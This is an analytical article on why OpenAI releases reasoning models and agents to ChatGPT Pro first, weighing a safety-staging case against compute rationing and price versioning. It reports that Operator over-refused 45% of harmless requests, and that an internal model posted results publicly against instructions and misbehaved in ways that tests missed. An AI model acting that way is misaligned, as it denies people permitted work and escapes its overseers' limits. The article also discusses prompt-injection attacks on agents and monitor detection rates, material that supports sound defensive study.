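# ChatGPT Pro as the first release channel for OpenAI's reasoning models and agents

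## ChatGPT Pro and the products it received first

ChatGPT Pro is the top subscription that OpenAI, the American AI company, sells to individual users of its chatbot, ChatGPT. It went on sale on 5 December 2024 at $200 a month. Since then, OpenAI has released several of its most computationally demanding products to Pro subscribers before anyone on a cheaper individual plan, and has kept a few of them off the cheaper plans. These products include language models that spend minutes on one answer, and agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, for example by operating a web browser.

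People disagree about why OpenAI releases products to Pro subscribers first. OpenAI has presented this partly as a precaution that lets it learn from a small group of users before widening access. It can equally be read as rationing, since these products use a great deal of computing power and Pro subscribers pay the most for it. A more sceptical view is that a Pro launch is an ordinary public launch with a high price and sometimes thinner safety documentation, because anybody with a credit card can join. How convincing each reading is depends largely on how long each product was limited to Pro subscribers and whether others ever got access.

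### The plans and their prices

ChatGPT has a free version and several paid plans. The cheapest is ChatGPT Go, which OpenAI first sold in India in August 2025 for ₹399 a month and extended to the rest of its markets in January 2026, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Go, now available worldwide* (2026). ChatGPT Plus costs $20 a month, and OpenAI reserves the right to cap messages when demand is high, according to its help page *What is ChatGPT Plus*. Pro is the tier above Plus. Organisations buy separate plans, which are Business (formerly Team), Enterprise, and Edu for universities. Several launches that people describe as "Pro-first" opened to one or more of these organisational plans on the same day.

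For $200, the first Pro subscribers got unlimited use of OpenAI's existing models and voice feature, plus exclusive access to o1 pro mode. Metz (2024), in *OpenAI just added a new Pro subscription for ChatGPT that's said to...*, noted that Plus cost a tenth as much. In its launch post, OpenAI named researchers, engineers and other heavy daily users as the intended buyers, and gave free subscriptions to ten medical researchers in the United States. It also promised to keep adding "compute-intensive" features to Pro and to bring "many" of the new capabilities to its other subscribers, which left open the possibility that some would stay exclusive to Pro.

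Pro remained a single plan at a single price for sixteen months. On 9 April 2026, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), the company added a $100 version alongside the $200 one. The cheaper version included GPT-5.4 Pro, then the successor to o1 pro mode, which halved the price of access to OpenAI's most intensive setting. OpenAI later closed the $200 version to new subscribers, then reopened it on 29 September 2026, the same day it introduced a third version at $500 a month. The $500 version offers larger usage allowances and Astra Ultrafast, a faster service for GPT-6 Astra, then the company's most capable public model. Subscribers to the $100 and $200 versions cannot unlock Astra Ultrafast, even by buying extra credits.

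The split lowered the price of access to products launched first on Pro. In early 2025, that access cost ten times as much as Plus. By the autumn of 2026, the entry price for OpenAI's newest agents was $100, or five times the price of Plus, as Keverenge (2026) noted in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*.

### Reasoning models and o1 pro mode

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, writes its answers one small piece of text at a time. A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a problem at length before answering, trying approaches, checking them and abandoning those that fail. OpenAI previewed its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024.

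Developers had long improved models by using more computing power to train them. With the reasoning model o1 and its successors, they could also improve the answers by using more while the model was answering, which the field calls test-time compute. The two main ways to do this are to let the model work longer on a single attempt, or to run the same question many times and combine the results, for instance by taking the most common answer.

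OpenAI later reported that deep research, one of the agents described below, completed a larger share of a set of expert-level tasks when allowed to take more steps. On GAIA, a public benchmark of questions that require browsing and several stages of work, it averaged 67.4 per cent with one attempt per question and 72.6 per cent when OpenAI combined 64 attempts. The gain of about five points took roughly 64 times as much computing, and that expense helps explain why a company might not offer such a setting to everybody.

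The first product of this sort in ChatGPT was o1 pro mode, a setting that ran a version of o1 with more computing power for each question. Only Pro subscribers could use it. OpenAI released the finished version of o1 to Plus and Team subscribers the same day, with Enterprise and Edu a week behind, according to a Verge article that techyes reposted as *OpenAI is charging $200 a month for an exclusive version of its...* (2024). OpenAI did not explain in its launch post whether pro mode worked longer on each question, made several attempts or combined the two. Subscribers chose pro mode from a menu, and ChatGPT displayed a progress bar because the answers took noticeably longer.

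OpenAI promoted pro mode mainly for its reliability. Its tests covered competition mathematics, competitive programming and doctoral-level science questions, and one comparison counted a question as solved only if the model answered it correctly in all four attempts. If a model has a probability *p* of answering a question correctly on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it passes with probability *p*⁴. Two models that succeed 90 and 95 per cent of the time on single attempts would therefore pass about 66 and 81 per cent of the time. Real attempts are not fully independent, since a model tends to get the same questions right repeatedly, so actual scores fall less steeply. The rule still favours consistency, which the extra computing was meant to improve.

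### Operator and deep research

The next two launches were different in kind, because they gave Pro subscribers systems that act.

OpenAI released Operator on 23 January 2025, only to Pro subscribers in the United States. It could fill in forms, order groceries or book a campsite through an ordinary web browser. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025), the model receives a screenshot of a browser window, works out the next step, and clicks, scrolls or types. It then receives a new screenshot showing the result and repeats the process. Because the model uses the same buttons and text fields as a person, it needs no special connection to the websites it visits.

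That generality also creates risks. An agent that makes a mistake may send the wrong email or place the wrong order, rather than just write a bad paragraph as a chatbot would. It is also exposed to prompt injection, in which an instruction hidden in a web page or file may lead the agent to act against its user's wishes. OpenAI trained Operator to hand control back to the user for passwords and payment details, to ask for approval before any significant action, and to refuse some tasks, such as banking transactions. A second model watched for suspicious behaviour and could pause the task. OpenAI called Operator a research preview and said it planned to extend it to Plus, Team and Enterprise. On 17 July 2025 it folded Operator into a broader product, ChatGPT agent, and announced that the separate Operator site would close.

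OpenAI released deep research on 2 February 2025, ten days after Operator. A user asks a question, and the system spends 5 to 30 minutes searching the web and reading, adjusting its search in response to what it finds, then produces a report with citations. It can also read uploaded files and run small programs to analyse data. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) reports a score of 26.6 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions in more than a hundred subjects, compared with 9.1 per cent for o1. The comparison somewhat favours deep research, because it could browse the web and run code. OpenAI acknowledged that the system sometimes invented facts and often failed to convey how uncertain it was.

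Deep research ran on an early version of o3, the successor to o1. OpenAI did not release o3 as a standalone model until 16 April, so Pro subscribers were the first members of the public to use a system built on the new generation of model. Safety testing matters more for such a release than for one like o1 pro mode, which gave Pro subscribers a stronger setting of a model that Plus subscribers also had.

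### How OpenAI describes and rates its releases

OpenAI reports on the safety of a major release in a system card, which describes the tests that the company and outside experts ran, the results, and the product's safeguards. Outsiders learn what a developer knew about a model's dangers at release mainly from the system card, so the timing of its publication matters almost as much as its content.

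The ratings in these cards come from the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for judging dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and deciding which safeguards a release needs. The version in force in early 2025 had four levels, from low to critical, and OpenAI could release a model only if it rated medium or below after safeguards. OpenAI rated the early o3 model behind deep research as medium. In April 2025 the company revised the framework around two thresholds, high and critical, and required strong safeguards before the release of any model that reached the high threshold. Neither version lists subscription prices as a safeguard.

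Iterative deployment is OpenAI's stated policy of releasing systems gradually and learning from real use at each step. The company cited the policy by name when it launched deep research, and said it expected to offer the product to Plus subscribers in about a month if its safety checks continued to go well.

### The launches, with dates

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse by making its Dots agentic...*, treats releasing products to higher tiers first as an OpenAI habit and gives Codex, the company's coding agent, as an earlier example. The table lists the main cases.

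Pulse, which OpenAI launched as an "early preview" in September 2025, did overnight research based on a user's past conversations and delivered short visual summaries each morning. Finances lets users in the United States connect their bank accounts and ask questions about their spending, though it cannot move money. ChatGPT Work is an agent for longer office tasks such as preparing reports and presentations. GPT-6.1 Sol is a general model that nearly matched GPT-6 Astra on coding and professional work at a fifth of the price to developers, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol*.

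One of these products, the dot, is an agent with its own computer in OpenAI's data centres, so it can keep working after the user closes the app. The user gives it a standing goal and access to chosen accounts. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes, for example, a dot that notices a rise in an internet bill and looks for a better deal, and one that spots a price cut on a recently bought television and starts a refund request once the user approves. In the United States, a dot can also make purchases with the user's approval.

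| Product | Opened to Pro | Opened to Plus | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pro received it early** | | | |
| Operator | 23 January 2025 (US only) | 17 July 2025, when ChatGPT agent replaced it | 175 |
| Deep research | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 | 23 |
| GPT-4.5 | 27 February 2025 | from 5 March 2025 | 6 |
| Codex | 16 May 2025 (also Team and Enterprise) | 3 June 2025 | 18 |
| Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Contacts connections | 12 August 2025 | 13 August 2025 | 1 |
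| Finances | 15 May 2026 (US only) | 26 June 2026 | 42 |
| ChatGPT Work on web and mobile | 9 July 2026 (also Enterprise and Edu) | planned for "the coming days" | a few |
| Dots | 29 September 2026 (also Business Premium) | 2 December 2026 | 64 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 29 September 2026 | by 30 September 2026 | 1 at most |
| **It stayed on Pro** | | | |
| o1 pro mode | 5 December 2024 | never | – |
| o3-pro | 10 June 2025 (also Team) | never | – |
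| Pulse | 25 September 2025 | never; OpenAI announced its retirement on 17 June 2026 | – |

Some of these intervals are less exact than they look. The 175 days for Operator end when another product replaced it, and Plus subscribers got that product over the following days. The 64 days for dots include a period of limited testing on Plus, which Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI is testing Dots personal agents on its $20 per month Plus tier* on 20 November, 52 days after launch. In the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland, dots had no Pro-only period. Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, attributes the delay there to regulatory approvals, and Pro and Plus subscribers got access together when the approvals came.

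GPT-6.1 Sol barely counts as a Pro-first launch, because Pro users' head start lasted only a few hours and applied only within ChatGPT. OpenAI wrote that the ChatGPT rollout was "starting with Pro users", but by the next morning in Tokyo, AI Watch's news report *OpenAI、Astra並み性能を5分の1の価格で実現した「GPT-6.1 Sol」をリリース* (2026) listed the model as available to Plus, Business, Enterprise and Edu users as well. Developers could already buy access through OpenAI's API, and GitHub (2026) announced general availability in its Copilot coding assistant on launch day.

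Operator and dots, which act on a user's behalf, took the longest to reach lower tiers, followed by Finances, which handles bank data. This is roughly what one would expect if caution determined the timing, but Codex and ChatGPT Work are agents too, and OpenAI brought them to lower tiers within weeks or days. Dots were also very expensive to run, so the dates alone cannot show how much of the delay was due to caution and how much to cost.

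### Launches that did not start with Pro

OpenAI has released many important products without a Pro-only period, including some more capable than those it gave to Pro subscribers first. The clearest example is ChatGPT agent, which reached Pro, Plus and Team subscribers within days of one another in July 2025. It combined the abilities of Operator and deep research, so it could do more than either and cause more harm. One can argue that six months of Operator had prepared OpenAI for a wider release, but also that if a paid tier were a necessary safety stage for agents, the stronger agent should have gone through it too.

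OpenAI has usually released its flagship models broadly. It began rolling out GPT-5 to Free, Plus, Pro and Team users together in August 2025, and kept only the most intensive version to Pro and Team. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) describes the desktop version of the ChatGPT Work agent as going to all tiers of users first, while on web and mobile Pro users received it before Plus users. Pro subscribers do not always get products first. A feature that records and summarises meetings went to Team subscribers on 4 June 2025, to Pro on 18 June and to Plus on 16 July.

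OpenAI has also limited early access with a waiting list instead of a higher-priced plan. In January 2026 it introduced a health feature that lets people connect their medical records, opened a waiting list, and admitted "a small group of early users". OpenAI had designed the feature for both the free and paid plans, and in July it opened access to adults in the United States on all of those plans. A waiting list lets a company choose how many people take part, and in principle which ones, whereas anyone willing to pay can join a subscription tier.

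### Early access and permanent exclusivity

A Pro release is a stage in a rollout only if the product later reaches other plans. Deep research, dots and Finances moved from Pro to Plus, so it makes sense to ask whether OpenAI used the interval to find and fix problems. That question doesn't apply to a product that never leaves Pro, because OpenAI is not preparing to release it to Plus, whatever it learns from Pro subscribers.

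The pro settings belong to this second group. When o3-pro replaced o1 pro mode in June 2025, OpenAI gave it to Pro and Team subscribers, and to Enterprise and Edu a week later, but not to Plus. GPT-5.1 Pro went to Pro subscribers that November. In June 2026 the company's redesigned model menu still marked the pro options "Pro plans only". The latest version, GPT-6 Pro, uses multiple agents to work on different parts of a question in parallel. Through each new version, for almost two years, the pro settings have been closed to Plus, Go and free users. Access has not strictly required paying $200, however, since the Team plan cost far less per person than Pro.

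Plus and Pro subscribers sometimes have access to the same model, but Pro subscribers can use it in more places. OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and extended it to Plus a day later, but only in ChatGPT Work and Codex. Notebookcheck reported that subscribers still needed Pro to use the model in the ordinary chat window.

Some products that launched on Pro never reached Plus or were later withdrawn from it. GPT-4.5 spread from Pro to Plus within about a week in early 2025, but by August OpenAI was again offering it only to Pro subscribers "due to GPUs", the processors that run the models. Pulse was still limited to Pro nine months after its launch, when OpenAI discontinued it and moved its daily updates into scheduled tasks, a feature also available to Plus subscribers. At launch, outsiders could not have known that Pulse would fare differently from deep research, since both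 were new, limited to Pro and described by OpenAI as early versions.

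## The case that Pro-first release is a safety stage

For some products, OpenAI announced in advance that the Pro launch was a first step and named a condition for the next one. The clearest case is Operator. "To ensure a safe and iterative rollout, we are starting small," OpenAI wrote in January 2025, adding that it would widen access once it was confident in the agent's "safety and usability at scale". OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025), a technical post published the same day, described the Pro-only launch as "in line with our iterative deployment strategy".

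OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) gives the fullest reason for a limited launch. Before the launch, OpenAI hired outside red teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, in twenty countries. Operator worked on the real internet, so OpenAI advised them to avoid tasks that could do real harm. In some cases they built mock websites, databases and emails to demonstrate an attack safely. OpenAI conceded that their findings might therefore understate the worst risks. It said it was limiting the launch for this reason, so that it could watch a small group's real use closely and strengthen the safeguards "before broader release".

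In an archived copy of the deep research announcement, printed on 21 February 2025, OpenAI similarly made the release to Plus users conditional on whether "all safety checks continue to meet our release standards". Until then, it would monitor the Pro release and test the product further. It also promised to publish a system card when it widened access, so Pro subscribers would use deep research before the card came out.

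On this view, the Pro-only period is the last part of testing, which OpenAI runs with real users because its testers cannot safely do everything real users will do.

### From GPT-2 to iterative deployment

AI developers were releasing systems in steps well before ChatGPT. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, an early language model, but held back the larger versions because it feared people would use them to write fake news, impersonate others or automate abuse. It then published four versions of increasing size over nine months. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explained that the time between releases let OpenAI analyse risks and use findings from the smaller models to make decisions about the larger ones. Research groups at four American institutions studied the model during this period. OpenAI's standard agreement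 required such research partners to report every four weeks and submit a written account at the end. By November OpenAI had found little sign of misuse, and it published the largest version.

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages by model size. Anyone could download each version, and OpenAI could not take it back. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) called this selective disclosure and argued for tighter control, with the developer keeping the model on its own servers and controlling who uses it and how. The developer can then monitor use, cap the number of requests, offer different tiers to different kinds of user, and withdraw a capability that turns out to be harmful. Operator fits much of this description, since it ran in a remote browser and OpenAI could cut off anyone who abused it. The policy paper *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) likewise gives the power to change access after launch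 as a key reason for releasing in stages. Shevlane also anticipated the difficulty that a developer that sells access has a commercial interest in deciding who gets it.

Experts have supported staged deployment, though less strongly than testing before release. In the survey *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), 38 experts gave staged deployment an average of 1.33 on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Risk assessment before deployment averaged 1.90 and red teaming 1.76.

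With GPT-3, which opened as a private beta in 2020, OpenAI moved from staging releases by model size to staging them by audience. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) lists "starting with a small user base" among its methods and describes what the company learned from use. OpenAI had prepared for political disinformation, but it also found spam for dubious medical products and people role-playing racist fantasies. It had capped the length of the model's answers because it thought long texts were the danger, but a pilot with a few customers showed that the cap had little effect on rule-breaking. OpenAI ended the waiting list once it was more confident that it could detect and stop misuse. It later promised a similar pattern for Operator.

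OpenAI has restated the policy several times since. *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) argues that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab", so new systems should be released gradually to "a steadily broadening group of people". *Planning for AGI and beyond* gives a second purpose for iterative deployment, which is to give people and institutions time to understand powerful AI and adapt to it. A $200 subscription serves this purpose much less well than it serves the search for faults, because adaptation calls for many people to encounter each new system early, while finding faults safely calls for few.

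OpenAI and one of its former staff have also disagreed about where the policy came from. In early 2025, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* described the company's treatment of GPT-2 as a product of an older outlook, in which developers treated each system with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". Under its newer outlook, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research and a co-author of the 2019 report, accused the company of rewriting history. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, Brundage argued that the gradual release of GPT-2 was already iterative deployment. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) partly agreed with Brundage, writing that the worry about GPT-2 was "misplaced" but that it led OpenAI to discover the strategy.

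The dispute matters for Pro because the term "iterative deployment" covers both slow and fast releases. Brundage counts the nine months of withholding GPT-2 as iterative deployment, and an immediate launch to everyone also counts if the developer watches and adjusts. When OpenAI cites the policy for a Pro launch, it commits to learning from use, but not to a stage of any particular size or length.

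Solaiman has shifted attention from what a developer releases to who can use it in practice. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) treat cost as one factor in access. They write that high costs can deter malicious users, but can also deter legitimate ones and make the benefits unfair. They add that the number of people with access affects how well a developer can manage the risks, which is the main argument for starting with Pro.

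### Why agents need a trial on the live web

The safety argument for releasing to Pro users first is stronger for agents than for chatbots. Testers can ask a chatbot the questions that users will ask and read the answers. An agent acts on other people's websites, and its behaviour depends on a site's layout that day and on what strangers have written there, which a laboratory copy would not reproduce very well.

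In OpenAI's small trials before launch, Operator's success rate varied with the task and the wording of the prompt. In ten attempts at each task, the agent built a shopping list in Todoist, a to-do app, every time, but found a suitable townhouse on the property site Redfin only three times. On Tagvenue, a site for hiring event spaces, it found a concert hall in eight of ten attempts when the prompt gave exact hours and mentioned the site's filters, and in three of ten without those hints. OpenAI could not test every website or predict how ordinary people would phrase their requests.

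Its test for harmful mistakes was also small. OpenAI gave the model, with its safeguards removed, 100 tasks like those it expected from users. The model made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. A user could have reversed eight of them within minutes, but the other five included an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date. A test of this size finds common errors but usually misses rare ones. A fault that occurs in one task in a thousand has only about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in 100 tasks, but is almost certain to appear in the 10,000 that even a modest group of subscribers can supply.

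Prompt injection is a further risk because attackers adapt. OpenAI tested the model on 31 attacks that had worked on earlier versions. Without defences, 62 per cent of them succeeded, compared with 23 per cent against the launch version. OpenAI checked the remaining cases by hand and judged only one truly concerning, which a separate monitor caught. However, OpenAI already knew all of these attacks, and it expected people to invent new ones once Operator was on the open web.

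Deep research falls between a chatbot and Operator in risk. It reads live web pages, which may contain hidden instructions, but it mostly writes a report instead of changing anything. The argument is weak for o1 pro mode, since Plus subscribers already had the underlying model.

### Operator's safeguards and what a small release could tune

The table sets out Operator's main safeguards at launch, with the test results that OpenAI gave for them.

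| Safeguard | How it worked | OpenAI's result before launch |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover | The user typed passwords and payment details, and Operator took no screenshots meanwhile | – |
| Confirmations | Operator asked before placing an order, sending an email or taking similar steps | Asked in 92% of the cases that called for it, over 607 test tasks |
| Watch mode | On sensitive sites such as email, Operator paused if the user left the page or became inactive | – |
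| Refused tasks | Operator declined banking transactions and high-stakes decisions | Declined 94% of such tasks |
| Monitor model | A second model paused the task when the screen seemed to contain a prompt injection | Caught 99% of 77 attacks, and flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens |

OpenAI also blocked some websites, including many gambling sites and drug and gun retailers, and trained the model to refuse harmful requests. It estimated that confirmations cut the risk from the model's mistakes by about 90 per cent. If that held in ordinary use, roughly one task in a hundred would still go wrong in some way.

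Each of these safeguards can fail by missing a danger or by interrupting for no reason. Needless interruptions can reduce safety as well as convenience, because a person who sees too many approval requests may start to approve them without reading. A red teamer hunting for faults will probably read every request, so a company has to watch ordinary users to find out how well confirmations work.

OpenAI wrote that it had made Operator's refusals "especially cautious" for the initial release. In the company's standard test, Operator wrongly refused 45 per cent of harmless requests, compared with 10 per cent for GPT-4o, the model it was built on. During a small launch, OpenAI can see which harmless tasks people actually ask for and loosen the rules for those first. In his 2026 essay, Altman describes the same approach as a general principle of erring on the side of caution and relaxing constraints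 as evidence comes in.

OpenAI could learn how often the monitor's alarms are correct on ordinary websites only by running Operator on those sites. In the test built from red-team attacks, nine in ten alarms were correct. Attacks are much rarer on ordinary websites, so false alarms could easily outnumber real ones there. The monitor wrongly flagged about one harmless screen in 300. If a task passes through 50 screens and false alarms are independent, about 15 per cent of such tasks would stop at least once without cause.

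A trial is useful only if the company can act on what it finds, and OpenAI could change the monitor quickly. After one red-teaming session turned up new attacks, OpenAI raised the share of attacks the monitor caught from 79 to 99 per cent in a day. It planned to respond to new suspicious patterns after the launch by adding them to the monitor within hours.

### Four premises and the evidence for each

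OpenAI has never set out its reasoning as a formal argument, but its statements imply one with four premises:

1. With fewer users, an unknown fault does less harm.
2. Early users notice and report faults better than later users would.
3. OpenAI uses what it learns before it widens access.
4. OpenAI would delay the wider release if it learned something bad.

Releasing to a small group first reduces the harm from a fault only between its discovery and its repair. Suppose a fault affects one task in 10,000 and OpenAI hears about one case in five. On average, the fault will occur five times before OpenAI hears of it, however many people use the product, though a small group will take longer to reach the fifth case. If the repair then takes three days, users who run 10,000 tasks a day will meet the fault about three more times, and users who run a million a day about 300 more times. Starting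 small therefore helps most with faults that are slow to fix, such as those that require retraining the model, and least with attacks that OpenAI can train the monitor to block in an afternoon.

To confirm this premise, OpenAI would need to publish the number of tasks and of harmful incidents at each stage. Harm that spreads beyond the user would count against it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a mild example from an internal test, in which a model posted a research result on a public website although its instructions were to share it only inside the company. Nobody was hurt, and OpenAI withdrew the post quickly, but other people had already seen the result and built on it, so a single run had an effect that OpenAI could not undo. A Pro-only period with few incidents is also weak evidence about what will happen after a wider release, because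 attackers have little reason to target an agent that few people use.

Better reporting would reduce the harm done before OpenAI discovers a problem. In the example above, if OpenAI heard about one case in two instead of one in five, it would learn of the problem after an average of two cases instead of five. In its launch posts for Operator, OpenAI mentions user feedback but does not claim that Pro subscribers are better at giving it. The best test of whether they are would be to compare reports per thousand tasks from Pro and Plus subscribers. The partners who studied GPT-2 had agreed to report regularly, while a Pro subscriber who notices something odd can close the window without reporting it.

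The safety case can hold without this premise, because OpenAI also collects information automatically. But automatic collection will reveal faults only if there are enough users with varied enough habits. A group of heavy professional users might never trigger the problems that beginners would run into on their first day.

Evidence that OpenAI uses what it learns in time would be a fault found during the Pro-only period, followed by a changed safeguard and a better test result, all before Plus subscribers got access. Opening the product to Plus with the same safeguards and failure rates would count against the premise. Something like this sequence happened in March 2025. When OpenAI offered Operator's underlying model to selected developers, it first ran new red-teaming exercises on the risks specific to developers and added monitoring for larger-scale misuse.

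The best example is OpenAI's limited internal release, in 2026, of a model that could work on its own for very long periods. The model misbehaved in ways that existing tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access. It built new tests from the failures, improved the model's training and added a monitor that reviews whole sequences of actions instead of single actions. When it replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access, still under monitoring. The episode strongly supports the idea that limited use reveals faults that tests miss. But the users were OpenAI's own staff, whose access the company could suspend without breaking a promise to paying customers.

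That pause is the closest thing to evidence that OpenAI would hold back a wider release after bad news. The evidence from Pro launches is weaker. OpenAI set no measurable standard for being "confident" in Operator. For deep research, it gave both a condition and a forecast of about a month, and Plus subscribers got access about a week earlier than forecast. That timing is consistent with safety checks that went well, but also with checks that were always unlikely to change the date. A published threshold, or a delay that OpenAI publicly attributed to something it had found, would be much stronger evidence.

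OpenAI would have to explain even a postponement, because safety was only one of the things that could delay a launch. The company set the safety condition for deep research in the same passage where it called the product "very compute intensive" and listed work on its technical infrastructure among the tasks for the coming weeks.

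## The case that Pro-first release is about computing cost and revenue

People who doubt the safety explanation often conclude that Pro comes first because of money, which could mean two things. One is that OpenAI has too few processors to offer everyone the products that need the most computing, so it rations them. The other is that some customers will pay far more than others for the same product, so OpenAI sells it to them earlier, or in a better form, at a higher price. OpenAI can do both at once. If computing became plentiful, it would no longer need to ration, but it could still earn extra revenue from eager customers.

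### Rationing and versioning

Economists use the word versioning for selling several forms of one product at different prices so that customers' choices reveal what they would pay. The forms can differ in quality, speed or release date. Sellers do this because they cannot see how much the product is worth to each customer. Shapiro and Varian (1998), in *Versioning*, explain that the aim is to get customers to "sort themselves into groups".

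In a companion note, Shapiro and Varian (1998) give the example of an emailed newsletter with 1,100 potential readers and no cost per copy. Impatient readers would pay $20 for Wednesday delivery but only $5 for Friday. Patient readers would pay $6 for Wednesday and $5 for Friday. The best single price is $6, which brings in $6,600.

Now suppose that 100 of the readers are impatient. The publisher can charge $20 for a pre-release on Wednesday and $5 for a general release on Friday. The impatient readers then bring in $2,000 and the patient ones $5,000, for a total of $7,000. The publisher holds back the $5 edition only to keep impatient readers from choosing it, since the delay doesn't lower its costs.

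A Pro-only period limits who can use a new model, which matters because an AI company needs computing power for every extra user. *Prediction-Assisted Pricing and Admission for LLM APIs with Stochastic Token Consumption* (2026) treats pricing and rationing as one problem for this reason. A long answer from a premium model can command a higher price, but it also takes up more capacity, and the seller doesn't know how much until the model has finished. If the seller accepts too many such requests early, it may have no room later for customers who would have paid more.

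The method in that paper gives each resource an internal price, which rises when the resource is overused and falls when it is underused. In simplified form, a request is worth accepting if

*p* > *λ* × *c*

where *p* is what the customer pays, *c* is the computing the request will probably need, and *λ* is the internal price of computing. When processors stand idle, *λ* is close to zero and selling AI is much like selling the newsletter. In a shortage *λ* is high, and the seller may do better to turn away a customer who pays a lot but uses even more.

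If OpenAI is rationing, we would expect it to cap each person's use, release its most compute-intensive products (but not its light ones) on Pro first, and relax the limits as capacity grows. In a shortage, it should also limit its heaviest users, even if they pay the most. If OpenAI is versioning, we would expect it to keep some features exclusive even though they cost little to run, and to refuse to sell them separately to people on cheaper plans.

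### The reasons OpenAI and Altman gave

OpenAI justified the $200 price in December 2024 by saying that more advanced AI "takes significantly more compute". It gave no safety reason for limiting o1 pro mode to the plan.

The clearest case of rationing was GPT-4.5, in February 2025. Quartz reported that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the model "giant" and "expensive" and said the company had wanted to release it to Plus and Pro together but was "out of GPUs". He said OpenAI did not like to operate this way and had failed to predict how fast demand would grow. Developers, who pay for each use, got the model on the same day as Pro subscribers.

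Altman linked cost to Pro more generally in September 2025, when he announced several "compute-intensive offerings" and wrote that "because of the associated costs" some features would start on Pro and some products would carry extra fees. According to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT is getting some exciting new features*, he also said that OpenAI still intended to lower its costs and make its services widely available. Pulse, the morning research feature, followed four days later.

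In the same post, Altman said OpenAI wanted to learn what a lot of computing could do for "interesting new ideas". This means learning from early users whether an expensive product is worth having, rather than whether it is safe. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's 'compute-intensive' next act better be dazzling* described the arrangement more critically, as asking paying users to help fund OpenAI's experiments.

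These statements are good evidence of what OpenAI's managers had in mind, partly because they are unflattering and a company gains little by announcing that it has run out of processors. But it is also easier to tell customers about "cost" than to say "we think you will pay more", so Altman's words are stronger evidence for rationing than against versioning.

### The price of a deep research report

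In its deep research announcement, OpenAI tied the date of the Plus release to safety checks, but it tied the limits on queries to cost. It explained that the longer a query takes to research, the more computing it needs, and it gave Pro subscribers up to 100 queries a month. OpenAI said all paying users would get much higher limits once it had a faster, cheaper version based on a smaller model.

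Before deep research was released to Plus subscribers, Altman said OpenAI would probably start with 10 uses a month for Plus and 2 for free users. BGR's *Here's How Often You Can Use Deep Research With ChatGPT Plus* noted that the Plus limit was proportional to the price. Around the launch of deep research, Altman had also described it as "50 cents of compute for 500 dollars of value". These figures allow a rough comparison of each plan's computing cost and revenue.

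| Plan | Monthly price | Reports a month | Price per report | Computing for all reports, at 50 cents each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro | $200 | 100 | $2 | $50 |
| Plus | $20 | 10 (planned) | $2 | $5 |
| Free | $0 | 2 (planned) | – | $1 |

Someone who wanted only deep research would have paid $2 a report on either plan, so Pro subscribers paid no premium per report. They paid extra for earlier access, because anyone who wanted even one report during the first 23 days needed the $200 plan, which cost $180 more than Plus.

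Pro subscribers also got unlimited use of o1, the more expensive o1 pro mode, and Operator, so we can't infer that OpenAI kept $150 of every $200 as profit. A month before deep research launched, Altman said the plan was losing money, so its other features must have cost a lot to run. Some subscribers would have used far fewer than 100 reports. The 50-cent figure comes from a promotional post and leaves out the cost of training the model.

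OpenAI could also have been short of processors even if reports cost an average of 50 cents each. Suppose a million Plus subscribers each ran their 10 reports a month. The computing would cost about $5 million, or a quarter of their subscription fees. But each report took 5 to 30 minutes, so an average of about 1,100 to 6,800 would be running at once, with more at busy times. OpenAI would need enough free processors on the day it gave subscribers access, whether or not the fees would eventually pay for them.

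Falling costs alone probably did not make the Plus release affordable after only 23 days. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a study of the prices that developers pay for language models, found that prices halved about every 1.1 years for the cheapest models and about every 1.55 years for mid-range ones. At those rates, prices fall by about 3 or 4 per cent in 23 days. The low cap on Plus did far more to make the release affordable, because it limited the maximum cost of each new user to a tenth of the maximum for a Pro user.

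The same study helps explain why the pro settings have not reached Plus, as deep research did. It found almost no steady fall in price among flagship models, because reasoning models cost on average 31.5 times as much as others. These figures are prices, which may include a large profit on top of costs. Still, if a company kept moving its heaviest setting to each new generation of model, that setting would not become cheap, even as older abilities did.

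In February 2025, Pro subscribers who had used up their 100 reports could not buy more, although some said they would have paid. This fits less well with the idea that OpenAI was trying to earn as much as possible, because selling extra reports for $2 seems profitable if each took 50 cents of computing. Either OpenAI lacked the capacity or it had not yet built a way to charge for extra use. Altman's comment that OpenAI still had to find a way to let people pay for computing "more dynamically" suggests that billing was at least part of the problem.

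### Flat fees and heavy users

A high price limits how many people subscribe, but a flat fee doesn't limit how much they use the product. The first Pro plan had this weakness, since it offered unlimited use of OpenAI's models for $200. It was also most likely to attract the people who would use it most.

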